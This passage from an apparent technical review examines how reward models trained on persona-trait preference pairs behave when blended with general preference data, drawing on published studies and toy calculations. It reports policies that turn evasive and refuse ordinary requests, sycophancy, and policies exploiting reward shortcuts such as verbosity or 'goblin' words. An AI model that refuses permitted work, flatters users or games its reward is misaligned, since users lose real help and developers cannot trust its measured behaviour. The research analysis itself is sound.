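High accuracy on a trait doesn't show that the reward model measures the trait itself. In the study by Tao and colleagues, verbosity is a plausible shortcut to high accuracy. They used an existing reward model to rate the benchmark's answers on five aspects, including verbosity, and counted how often the answer people chose had the higher rating. Always choosing the answer rated more verbose would be right on 84% of the user-specific questions in the Easy tier, 70% in the Medium tier and 61% in the Hard tier. The blended reward models scored 86–89%, 68–72% and 57–65% on the same tiers.

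These similar figures don't prove that the reward models relied on verbosity, since they may have got different questions right. Ratings for helpfulness did almost as well as those for verbosity, at 78%, 71% and 65%. Tao and colleagues also calculated correlations over the whole list of answers. They found that none of the five aspects was closely related to whether an answer was chosen, and concluded that personalisation is distinct from them. But that calculation pools answers to different questions, while a reward model in this benchmark compares two answers to the same question. The comparison within pairs is closer to the task, and by that measure verbosity could still explain much of the improvement. A test with tailored and generic answers of equal length would help show whether it does.

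Kundu and colleagues found a subtler problem that arises when the same assistant writes both answers in a pair. They trained three 175-billion-parameter trait models, each on answers from an assistant of a different size (6.4, 22 or 175 billion parameters). The questions, principles and labelling model stayed the same. The trait model trained on the smallest assistant's answers consistently did best, even though a larger assistant presumably writes better answers.

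The researchers' explanation, which they describe as unconfirmed, is that a small assistant's two answers to a question tend to differ in meaning, while a large assistant's tend to make much the same point in different words. When the answers mean the same thing, the labelling model's choice may depend on their structure, and the reward model may then learn patterns unrelated to the trait. The researchers tried sampling the largest assistant's answers at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, but this had a negligible effect. They suggest that it mainly changes the syntax of the answers, not the ideas. If the explanation is right, a developer who uses one model for both answers still has to check that the answers differ in the trait.

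The chosen and rejected answers in mo's sycophancy pairs came from different models, and the first policy had already trained on the chosen ones. During reinforcement learning, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell 43%, from 3.55 to 2.03. If these figures are in nats per token, which the post doesn't specify, the drop is equivalent to going from about 35 equally likely next tokens to about 8. mo interprets the drop as mode collapse, in which a policy settles on a few high-scoring patterns.

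The fall in entropy alone is weak evidence against the reward model, because reinforcement learning usually reduces variety even when the reward model is good. mo doesn't report a comparable run against a general reward model, which would show how much of the fall is normal. Entropy was similarly unstable in the later runs that produced neither the odd openings nor any sycophancy. mo takes this as a sign that the fault lay in the reward model rather than the reinforcement learning settings.

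A second measurement fits the idea of a shallow change. In 2,000 trials per model, mo had the model choose which of two traits, such as "mystical" and "analytical", it would rather adopt. Another language model judged which trait the reply showed, and mo used the results to rank 144 traits. After DPO and fine-tuning, the ranking still correlated at 0.42 with the original model's. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each trait appeared in only about 28 trials on average, so noise will have lowered both figures. Noise can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because the two trained models' rankings correlated at 0.48 with each other. mo concludes that reinforcement learning changed the character more aggressively but more superficially than DPO and fine-tuning did.

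This case's lesson about blending is unclear because, as noted earlier, mo first describes mixing general helpfulness pairs into the reward model's training and later leaves that step to future work. The first passage may describe the standard recipe rather than the experiment. mo followed a recipe from Thinking Machines, which makes the model training service Tinker, and the company's tutorial, *rlhf pipeline*, uses HHH, a general dataset named for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

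The discussion of the results makes the trait-only reading more likely, because mo describes the reward model as trained on teacher-versus-student preferences and suggests general data as a way to stop it from collapsing onto style. If that reading is right, a trait-only reward model learned to recognise a writing style. If the training did include general pairs, blending them in at an unknown ratio failed to prevent the problem. The post links to its code and datasets, but its text alone doesn't resolve the contradiction, so the case can't support a claim for or against blending.

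### Judgement on questions unrelated to the trait

A reward model that detects its trait accurately may still score everything else poorly. Kundu and colleagues checked this with two sets of human-labelled comparisons. The first contained 500 pairs for which four crowdworkers agreed on the more harmless answer. The second contained 438 pairs that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

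The largest trait model judged harmlessness better than the reward model trained only on helpfulness, even though its training had not targeted ordinary harms such as toxic language or illegal advice. But it was notably worse than the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger trait models were better at recognising the five tendencies but less accurate on the crowdworkers' harmlessness comparisons. This suggests a trade-off between learning the trait and judging other matters, although the researchers did not investigate its cause.

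One experiment separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the questions and answers. The same labelling model judged the pairs from the trait model's training set again, this time using principles about what is best for humanity. One principle was to choose the response that a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Only the labels changed. The reward model trained on the new labels beat the trait model on both sets of general comparisons but did slightly worse on the five tendencies. Its weakest result was on self-identity, where it scored the harmless reply higher only about 60% of the time.

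Part of the trait model's weakness therefore came from its narrow labelling rule. A pair written to test a desire for power also contains information about honesty, tact and usefulness, and a broader rule lets the label reflect some of it. The questions mattered too. Kundu and colleagues used the same broad principles to train another reward model on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, and it judged harmlessness better still, outperforming the reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness. These results depended on the labelling model, which had to interpret "best for humanity" in each case. The broad principles seemed to work for recognising the five tendencies only in models with 175 billion parameters, although smaller models learned to judge harmlessness fairly well.

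Tao and colleagues did not test whether their persona pairs damaged general judgement. In their "General" columns, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% when trained on HelpSteer2 data alone and 75.1% when trained on the blend. Those columns cover everyday questions, but the model still has to pick the answer that better suits a profile, so they measure personalisation and would not reveal a drop in factual or mathematical judgement. The researchers also did not train a model on the persona pairs alone, so it is impossible to tell what the 3,632 general pairs contributed.

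### What policies did under a trait-focused reward

Kundu and colleagues never used their trait model to train a policy. They used it as a measuring instrument, to score policies that they had trained against other reward models. Their reinforcement learning experiments compared three reward models with 175 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Pairs labelled by AI | Human helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
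| Good for humanity, without helpfulness data | 97,706, using the broad principles | 0 |
| Good for humanity, with helpfulness data | The same 97,706 | 97,706 |
| Conventional Constitutional AI | 97,706, using harmlessness principles | 97,706 |

All three runs also included helpfulness in two other ways. Each started from a policy already trained for helpfulness with 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and half of the prompts in the new training were requests for help or advice. A quarter of the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, and the remaining quarter were about the problematic traits. The run without helpfulness data therefore started with a helpful policy and continued training on ordinary requests, but its reward model had not been trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

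That policy seemed to perform best after about 250 steps and then became evasive, often opening its answers with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". Kundu and colleagues show the change with a playful question about whether it would choose immortality or limitless power. At the start, the policy picked immortality and gave reasons. After 250 steps, it declined to choose and explained that it had no desires or goals. After 500 steps, it said it was not designed to advise on complex ethical questions and offered mental health resources. When asked at that stage what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school, it described itself as a digital assistant for tasks such as setting reminders and searching the web.

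Crowdworkers who compared the policies' answers found the policy whose reward model lacked helpfulness data progressively less helpful. They eventually rated it as less harmless too, because their instructions were to penalize evasion when both answers were harmless. The policy whose reward model included helpfulness data was about as helpful as the conventional policy and nearly as harmless, and it still expressed far less desire for power or self-preservation.

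Kundu and colleagues hypothesize that the evasiveness comes mainly from the missing helpfulness data. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because adding helpfulness pairs also doubled the size of the dataset and changed the form of the labels. Human helpfulness labels only mark one answer as better, so the researchers converted the labelling model's probabilities into the same all-or-nothing form. The reward model without helpfulness data was trained on the probabilities themselves.

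The change in labels probably doesn't explain the result. All-or-nothing labels let scores rise more steeply with a trait, so the policy trained with helpfulness data should have been more likely to go to extremes, yet it was the one that stayed balanced. The result also fits the earlier argument that noisy labels slow a policy's drift without giving it a stopping point. The larger dataset is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a reward model trained on twice as many pairs may be more robust whatever those pairs contain. A run with 97,706 additional good-for-humanity pairs in place of the helpfulness pairs would have shown whether dataset size was responsible.

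Adding helpfulness data did not eliminate the policy's reluctance to express opinions. When asked whether it would say that people should welcome immigrants, the policy trained with this data replied that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues. Both good-for-humanity policies mostly declined to state a preference across more than 100 sets of questions about personality, politics, ethics and similar matters. The helpfulness data therefore seems to have kept the policy from becoming useless while leaving much of its reluctance in place.

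A harmfulness score alone could have hidden the failure. When Kundu and colleagues also scored the policies with a model trained to predict how harmful a conversation was, the evasive policy looked the most harmless of the three, because refusing to engage does no obvious harm. A developer who evaluates a persona only by measuring that persona could likewise mistake the most collapsed policy for the most successful one.

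OpenAI found a far more specific side effect in a deployed product, where its models kept mentioning goblins. It published its investigation a year after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and the company traced much of it to users of the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

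The system prompt's instruction to use playful language explained some of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. As with the openings in mo's experiment, a reward meant to encourage a whole manner of speaking unintentionally favoured one easily repeated feature of it.

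The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was in any of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have been for playfulness in general. The policy learns to use the word either way, but if the reward is for playfulness, the policy could learn to use a different word once goblins are removed. OpenAI did find other such words, namely raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

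OpenAI doesn't state how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a reward model trained on trait-only pairs, a reward model trained on a blend, or a language model grading from written instructions. The case therefore isn't evidence that trait-only pairs caused the problem. The audit singled out the Nerdy reward from among several, and the habit grew despite the others, so using several rewards is not a sufficient safeguard.

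OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to answers without the prompt. As creature words became more common in the Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the others, though the absolute numbers there were presumably much smaller. Rewarding a trait only under a certain system prompt may therefore not confine it to that prompt.

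The habit then also spread through reuse of the model's own output. Developers often collect a model's answers from reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The company never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Once such examples are in the data, correcting the reward model no longer removes the habit.

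OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request.

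## What general preference pairs change in the learned reward

None of the four cases isolates what general pairs do to a reward model, but the training loss makes much of it possible to calculate. A developer who blends the two sources minimises a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − λ) · trait loss + λ · general loss

Each part is the average Bradley–Terry loss over one source's pairs, and λ is the weight on general preference data. If every pair counts equally, 10,000 trait pairs and 30,000 general ones give λ = 0.75.

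### How the ratio sets the slope

Let the reward be wt, as before, and suppose the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of the trait. In the trait pairs, the answer with more of the trait wins 90% of the time, with reversed labels making up the rest. In the general pairs, annotators find the trait slightly annoying and choose that answer only 30% of the time. If the reward model uses the same w everywhere, only the pooled rate matters:

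p = 0.9 · (1 − λ) + 0.3 · λ = 0.9 − 0.6λ

The loss is lowest at w = ln( p/(1 − p) ). The last column of the table uses the earlier toy model, in which the best policy has an average trait strength of w/β.

| λ | Pooled rate | Trait weight w | Average trait strength at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 44 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.10 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.41 | 8 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 45% | −0.20 | −4 |
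| 1 | 30% | −0.85 | −17 |

The ratio therefore determines how steep the reward is and whether more of the trait raises or lowers it, but doesn't give the reward a peak. More of the trait always raises the policy's reward when λ is below 2/3 and always lowers it when λ is above 2/3.

In principle, a developer could tune λ until the policy stops at level 1, which takes λ = 0.646 at β = 0.05. But λ = 0.625 would give level 2, so an error of about two percentage points in the mixture doubles the level. The right λ also depends on rates that nobody knows precisely. If general annotators chose the answer with more of the trait 35% of the time instead of 30%, the mixture tuned for level 1 would produce an average level of 3.6.

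General pairs reliably keep w from growing without limit, as it does when persona labels are unanimous. When only 10% of the pairs are general pairs of the kind described here, the pooled rate is 93% and w settles at 2.6. Random label noise also limits w, but general annotators who consistently object can make the slope negative.

### What the general pairs need to contain

Most general pairs differ from the ones in this example. Two answers to a programming question are usually about equally warm, and a trait that both answers share equally cancels out of the loss. We can model these pairs by adding a second quantity, q, for answer quality, so that the reward is wt + vq. We assume that the trait pairs don't differ in quality, that the general pairs differ by one unit of quality but not in the trait, and that the better answer wins 75% of the general comparisons.

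The loss then splits into two problems. The trait pairs give w = ln 9, or 2.2, and the general pairs give v = ln 3, or 1.1. These values are the same for every λ between 0 and 1. Blending improves the reward by adding a quality term, but it doesn't change the trait weight. If the trait labels are unanimous, a larger share of general pairs makes w grow more slowly but doesn't stop it from growing.

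With these two weights, one extra unit of the trait raises the reward as much as two extra units of quality, so the reward model would score a warmer answer above one that is clearly more useful. This imbalance is a by-product of the persona labels being more consistent than the annotators' quality labels, and it grows as the persona labels become more consistent. At 99% agreement, one unit of the trait would count as much as 4.2 units of quality.

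The nominal mixture ratio can therefore be misleading. In the blend of 10,000 trait pairs and 30,000 general ones, if only a tenth of the general pairs vary the trait and annotators still reject it in 70% of those, the effective λ for the trait weight is 0.23 rather than 0.75, and w is 1.16 rather than −0.20.

The exchange rate changes only if the data include pairs in which trait and quality conflict. Suppose a third set compares an answer that has one more unit of the trait with an answer that has one more unit of quality, and judges pick the higher-quality answer 60% of the time. If the three sets are weighted equally, the loss is lowest at about w = 1.51 and v = 1.59. A unit of the trait is then worth 0.95 units of quality, less than half the earlier figure.

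A quality term can also limit the trait indirectly, even though the reward is still linear in t, because answers usually get worse when a persona takes over. If trait level t lowers quality by t²/4 units, the highest-scoring answer has a trait level equal to twice the exchange rate. That level is 4 without the conflict pairs and 1.9 with them. This works only if the reward model penalizes the loss of quality at high trait levels, and ordinary general data may not train it to. In the toy model, about one ordinary answer in 740 reaches level 3, so 30,000 general pairs would contain only about 80 such answers.

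Pairs that compare a moderate answer with an excessive one address the problem directly. Suppose the reward is at − bt², where t is the level of the trait, so that it can rise and then fall. If level 1 beats level 0 in 90% of comparisons and beats level 3 in 80%, the curve fits both rates exactly with a = 3.16 and b = 0.96, and it peaks at about t = 1.6. The ratio between the two kinds of pairs does not affect this result, because the same curve fits both rates.

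The reward model must also be able to represent a peak. A linear reward wt fitted to equal numbers of these same pairs gets a weight of −0.16, so it ranks the ordinary answer above the moderate persona answer, which won 90% of the time. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves more generally that wrongly assuming linear preferences can distort the preferences a model learns and the rankings it produces. A neural reward model is flexible enough to avoid this error, but its flexibility causes a different problem in blended data.

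### Recognising where a pair came from

The calculations so far used one trait weight for all prompts. But a network can learn a different weight for each kind of prompt, and the prompts in persona data are often easy to tell apart from general ones. A set built to bring out a gentle persona may consist mostly of messages from people in distress, while general data contain requests for code, summaries and recipes. The reward model could then learn w = 2.2 for messages from people in distress and w = −0.85 for the general requests.

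Training strongly favours separate trait weights for the two sources. In the first example at λ = 0.5, they reduce the average loss to 0.468, from 0.673 with a single trait weight. Accuracy on held-out pairs rises from 60% to 80%, so the model would look better on the usual check.

In Anthropic's public preference data, most prompts in the helpfulness half are harmless questions and requests, while most prompts in the harmlessness half are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that reward models trained on both halves identified the type of prompt and applied the matching standard.

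For a persona, this can be partly what the developer wants, since the assistant might be meant to joke in conversation and stay serious about tax. But on prompts that resemble the persona data, the reward rises with the trait as it would have without the general pairs. On prompts that resemble neither source, the calculation does not determine which weight the model would apply.

The remedy is to apply both standards to the same prompts. To study conflicting labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the standard could no longer be inferred from the prompt. This reduced label quality somewhat. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which the researchers describe as similar to researcher-annotator agreement in the original project. A developer with persona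 data could likewise collect helpfulness judgements on the persona prompts.

### One score for two standards

Once the prompt no longer identifies the source, the reward model has to combine two standards in one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator followed. They prove that, under certain conditions, Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that an answer beats the other answers.

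Suppose there are three possible answers to a message: a plain one, a warm one and a gushing one. The persona labels rank gushing above warm and warm above plain. The general annotators put warm first, plain second and gushing last. With a share λ of general labels, the average win rates are:

- gushing: 1 − λ
- warm: (1 + λ)/2
- plain: λ/2

The gushing answer gets the highest score if λ is below 1/3, and the warm answer does if λ is above it. In a direct vote between the two, warm would need more than half the labels. It needs fewer here because everyone ranks it above plain, which raises its score. The outcome therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset. With two plain answers instead of one, the threshold would fall to 1/4, even though everyone's preferences between warm and gushing would be unchanged.

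Borda counts also ignore how strongly each judge prefers an answer. In an example from the paper's appendix, one answer is worth 10 points to 60% of judges and 0 to the rest. A second is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 point to the rest, and a third is worth 2 points to everyone. The first has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Yet the second gets the highest Borda count, 0.60 against 0.57 for the first, because it beats the third in 90% of comparisons. Similarly, in a persona blend, an annotator appalled by a joke about an overdose has no more influence than one who slightly prefers a joke about the weather.

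The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers. Persona data violate the last assumption, since they compare persona answers only with ordinary ones. So the exact thresholds won't carry over to a real blend, but information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another will still be lost, because binary labels don't record it.

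Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling by training reward models based on Llama 2 7B on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both, for roughly the same number of steps. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher in 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They also measured each model's agreement with annotators on helpfulness.

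| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness labels judged helpfulness no better than guessing. Adding helpfulness labels recovered about four-fifths of the missing accuracy but lost much of the protection against jailbreaks, because the harmful answers were often the more helpful ones. Harmlessness is a broader target than a persona, but blending persona data with general data could produce a similar compromise, in which the reward model rewards the persona less reliably and judges helpfulness slightly worse than a general model.

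### Keeping the standards apart

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that one standard rates highly and another rates poorly should get a large σ. The policy can then maximise a cautious figure, such as the score the answer would exceed 99% of the time. If the gushing answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the warm answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the gushing answer wins on the mean but gets a cautious score of −3.7 against −0.7.

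On the jailbreak test, a version of this method cut the rate at which the harmful answer scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no change in helpfulness accuracy. The rate was 25.1% for the ordinary blended model and 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. The method relies on disagreement in the labels, so it can't widen the range of scores for a gushing answer if no general annotator ever compared one with a restrained answer.

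Mixture models take the separation further by learning several reward functions at once. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each label comes from one of K groups with different preferences. Their model has K scoring layers and a router, a small network that estimates from the prompt how much weight each layer should get:

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_k f_k(x) · σ( r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected) )

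Here f_k(x) is the router's weight for layer k, and the weights add up to one. Earlier mixture methods used the same weights for every prompt. In a second stage, MiCRo adjusts the router using a small number of comparisons that come with extra context, such as a user's instructions. It gives more weight to the layers that best predicted those choices. Shen and colleagues report that the full method matches fully supervised methods.

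The justification for the design is a proof that a single Bradley–Terry model has irreducible error when groups disagree. In the example with rates of 90% and 30%, the proof shows that the loss of any single model is at least 0.648 when λ = 0.5. The best single model has a loss of 0.673, while someone who knew the source of each pair could reach 0.468.

However, this improvement is possible only if something reveals which group each label came from. If one group prefers the answer with more of the trait 90% of the time, another group of equal size prefers it 30% of the time, and the prompts carry no hint of the group, a mixture model predicts that this answer wins 60% of the time, as a single model does. The labels are equally consistent with two groups that have opposite tastes and with one group that mildly favours the trait. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies which explanations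 are compatible with a fixed pattern of binary choices.

Developers who blend persona and general data know which file each pair came from, so, unlike in the setting of this theory, they don't need an algorithm to discover the groups. Separating the groups would not give the persona reward a peak, because the router only sets how much weight that reward gets.

### General data have preferences of their own

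In the cases discussed so far, general annotators have disliked the trait or ignored it. For some personas, though, general preference data shift the learned reward in the same direction as the trait pairs.

Length and formatting are the simplest cases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

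The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward models they tested chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the more structured one 89.5% of the time. People also liked the structured versions, so the models' preference for structure alone doesn't show a fault. But across five features (length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), having more of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Reward models can therefore turn a slight preference in general data into a stronger one. The human figures come from only 100 rewritten pairs per feature.

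Agreement with the user matters more for personas, since a warm or supportive assistant is likely to agree often. In the classic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression, which in effect estimates a weight like w for each feature. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer annotators chose, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24, compared with 2.2 for trait pairs that favour the trait 90% of the time.

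*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) narrows the claim by separating agreement with sound claims from agreement with unsound ones. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in agreement.

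Much of this preference for agreement is reasonable. For valid factual claims, agreement had an advantage of over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally want flattery, but add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward.

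Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena. If trait pairs favour an agreeable persona 90% of the time and general pairs favour it 59% of the time, no mixture ratio brings the weight in the pooled calculation to zero. Even when general pairs make up 75% of the mixture (λ = 0.75), the weight is about 0.69. Community Alignment, at about 52%, would bring it closer to zero but would still slightly favour the persona. The same general data that would lower the reward for a blunt or sarcastic persona could therefore leave a flattering one with a substantial reward.

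Using a language model to label the general pairs may add to the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, but the reward models they tested were close to people on this feature.

General post-training can narrow a model's persona even when nobody intends it to. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, July 2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. Replies were sorted by whether they comforted or challenged the person and by whether they supported realistic, independent decisions. A language model classified 46.2% of popular human replies as supportive and reassuring, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the model.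 The paper calls this narrowing "persona collapse". The term describes the behaviour of policies, so the result isn't direct evidence that a reward model has collapsed onto a trait.

Preference data may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues also tested successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. The reassuring share was 26.9% in the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final version. Most of the increase came before any preference training. Kumar and colleagues caution that comparing released versions doesn't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

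General pairs written by a current model this uniform would add information about quality but very little about when reassurance is excessive. If 91.3% of a model's advice is reassuring, two independent replies differ on that trait at most about 16% of the time, and at 99.8% they differ in fewer than one pair in 200. Two human replies drawn at random would differ about half the time.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to fix the problem, using rewards from a language model judge instead of a learned reward model. After reinforcement learning for advice quality alone, the model challenged the user in 28.6% of the cases that called for it. The figure was 51.0% when they first fine-tuned the model on its own replies that best matched the human approach, and then trained it for quality. The quality reward never used the human replies, but adding it raised the match with the human approach from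 32.6% to 40.7%. General feedback on quality can thus support a persona taught by other data. Human raters expected the resulting model to give more long-term help than the original, but rated its advice as more harmful, whereas the language model judges had rated it as less harmful.

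## Ways to combine trait and general preferences, and their results

Developers can combine persona data with general data in three main ways. Pooled training mixes all the pairs and trains one reward model on them in a single run. Staged training trains one model on one kind of pair, then on the other. The third approach trains a separate reward model on each kind of data and combines their scores with a formula during reinforcement learning.

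The experiments below date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Several combined helpfulness with harmlessness rather than with a persona, but the difficulty is similar because an answer can do very well on one standard by neglecting the other.

### Pooled training

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) pooled two datasets that Anthropic collected separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the rejected one.

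Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did "much worse than chance" on the other, meaning that they systematically preferred the wrong answer. A harmlessness model would do this if it had learned to favour refusals, since the less helpful reply to an ordinary request is often the more evasive one. The size of the effect varies between studies. Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmlessness-only model scored at chance on helpfulness.

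Reward models trained on both datasets learned to prefer helpful answers when requests were ordinary and polite refusals when they were harmful. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models did better on preference pairs from both datasets and were much less sensitive to the mixture ratio, possibly because larger networks can more easily distinguish the two kinds of prompt. That ability would not limit a persona on prompts that resemble the persona data.

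Pooling made the scores slightly underconfident, whereas models trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated. An underconfident reward model gives smaller score gaps than the annotators' agreement justifies. This is a mild fault that slightly strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

Pooling also works well when the datasets don't conflict. Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data and found no loss of accuracy on either task. Requests for summaries are easy to recognise, and the other data don't penalise good summaries. Persona data are harder to pool because a persona is meant to affect answers to every kind of request.

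A model trained on a blend can still misjudge a quality if few of its training pairs differ in that quality. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the pooled model reached 86% accuracy, but its three confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a polished answer with subtle errors to a reply that admitted not knowing. Anthropic's researchers wrote the polished answer, and its difference from the model-written answers in the training data may explain part of the failure.

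The problem became more visible in reinforcement learning. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues compared a policy's scores with those of the answers in the training pairs. The policy's harmlessness score was among the highest in that range, while its helpfulness score was still typical. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

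They think this happened because a policy can score very well on harmlessness with a reply like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being useful. They would have preferred a reply that explained why the request was harmful, but reward models had little chance to learn this from their data. Crowdworkers had always selected the more harmful reply, so conversations got worse as they went on and contained few examples of excellent behaviour. Kundu and colleagues' policy also turned evasive when its reward model lacked helpfulness data.

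A conspicuous persona is also easy to display. For example, a policy can learn to add warm phrases to every answer long before it learns to give better advice, so a reward model that balances warmth and usefulness sensibly may still produce a policy that is too warm and only moderately useful. Adding pairs that compare a crude display of the persona with a skilful one would address this more directly than raising the share of general pairs.

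### A safety model with 10% helpfulness data

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it expected a single model to struggle with both, but it trained each on some of both kinds of data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's own helpfulness pairs, plus equal parts sampled from its safety pairs and from public datasets. The safety model used all of Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, with helpfulness pairs making up 10% of the mixture.

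Meta arrived at these proportions by experiment, finding that 10% helpfulness data was especially useful for accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data. In another 35%, both answers were unsafe, and only 18% compared a safe answer with an unsafe one. A coarse division into safe and unsafe therefore couldn't explain the annotator's choice in 82% of pairs.

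A persona reward model will often be in the same situation. Once a policy has learned to be warm, nearly all its answers will be warm, and the reward model has to rank them by other qualities. Trait-only pairs provide little training for this.

Meta tested both reward models on held-out pairs, and the results show how much general judgement the focused model had:

| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
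|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta safety, one answer significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta helpfulness, one answer significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

The safety model was only 1.7 points better than the helpfulness model on Meta's safety pairs, but 7 points worse on Meta's helpfulness pairs and almost 17 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Even when annotators thought one answer was significantly more helpful, the safety model scored the other one higher about a third of the time. So 10% general data was enough to help with close safety comparisons, but not to make the model good at judging helpfulness. Both models trained on mixed data, so the table can't show how much worse the safety model would have been without the 10%.

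Meta also changed the loss to use information that ordinary labels discard. Its annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-point scale, and the training loss became

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

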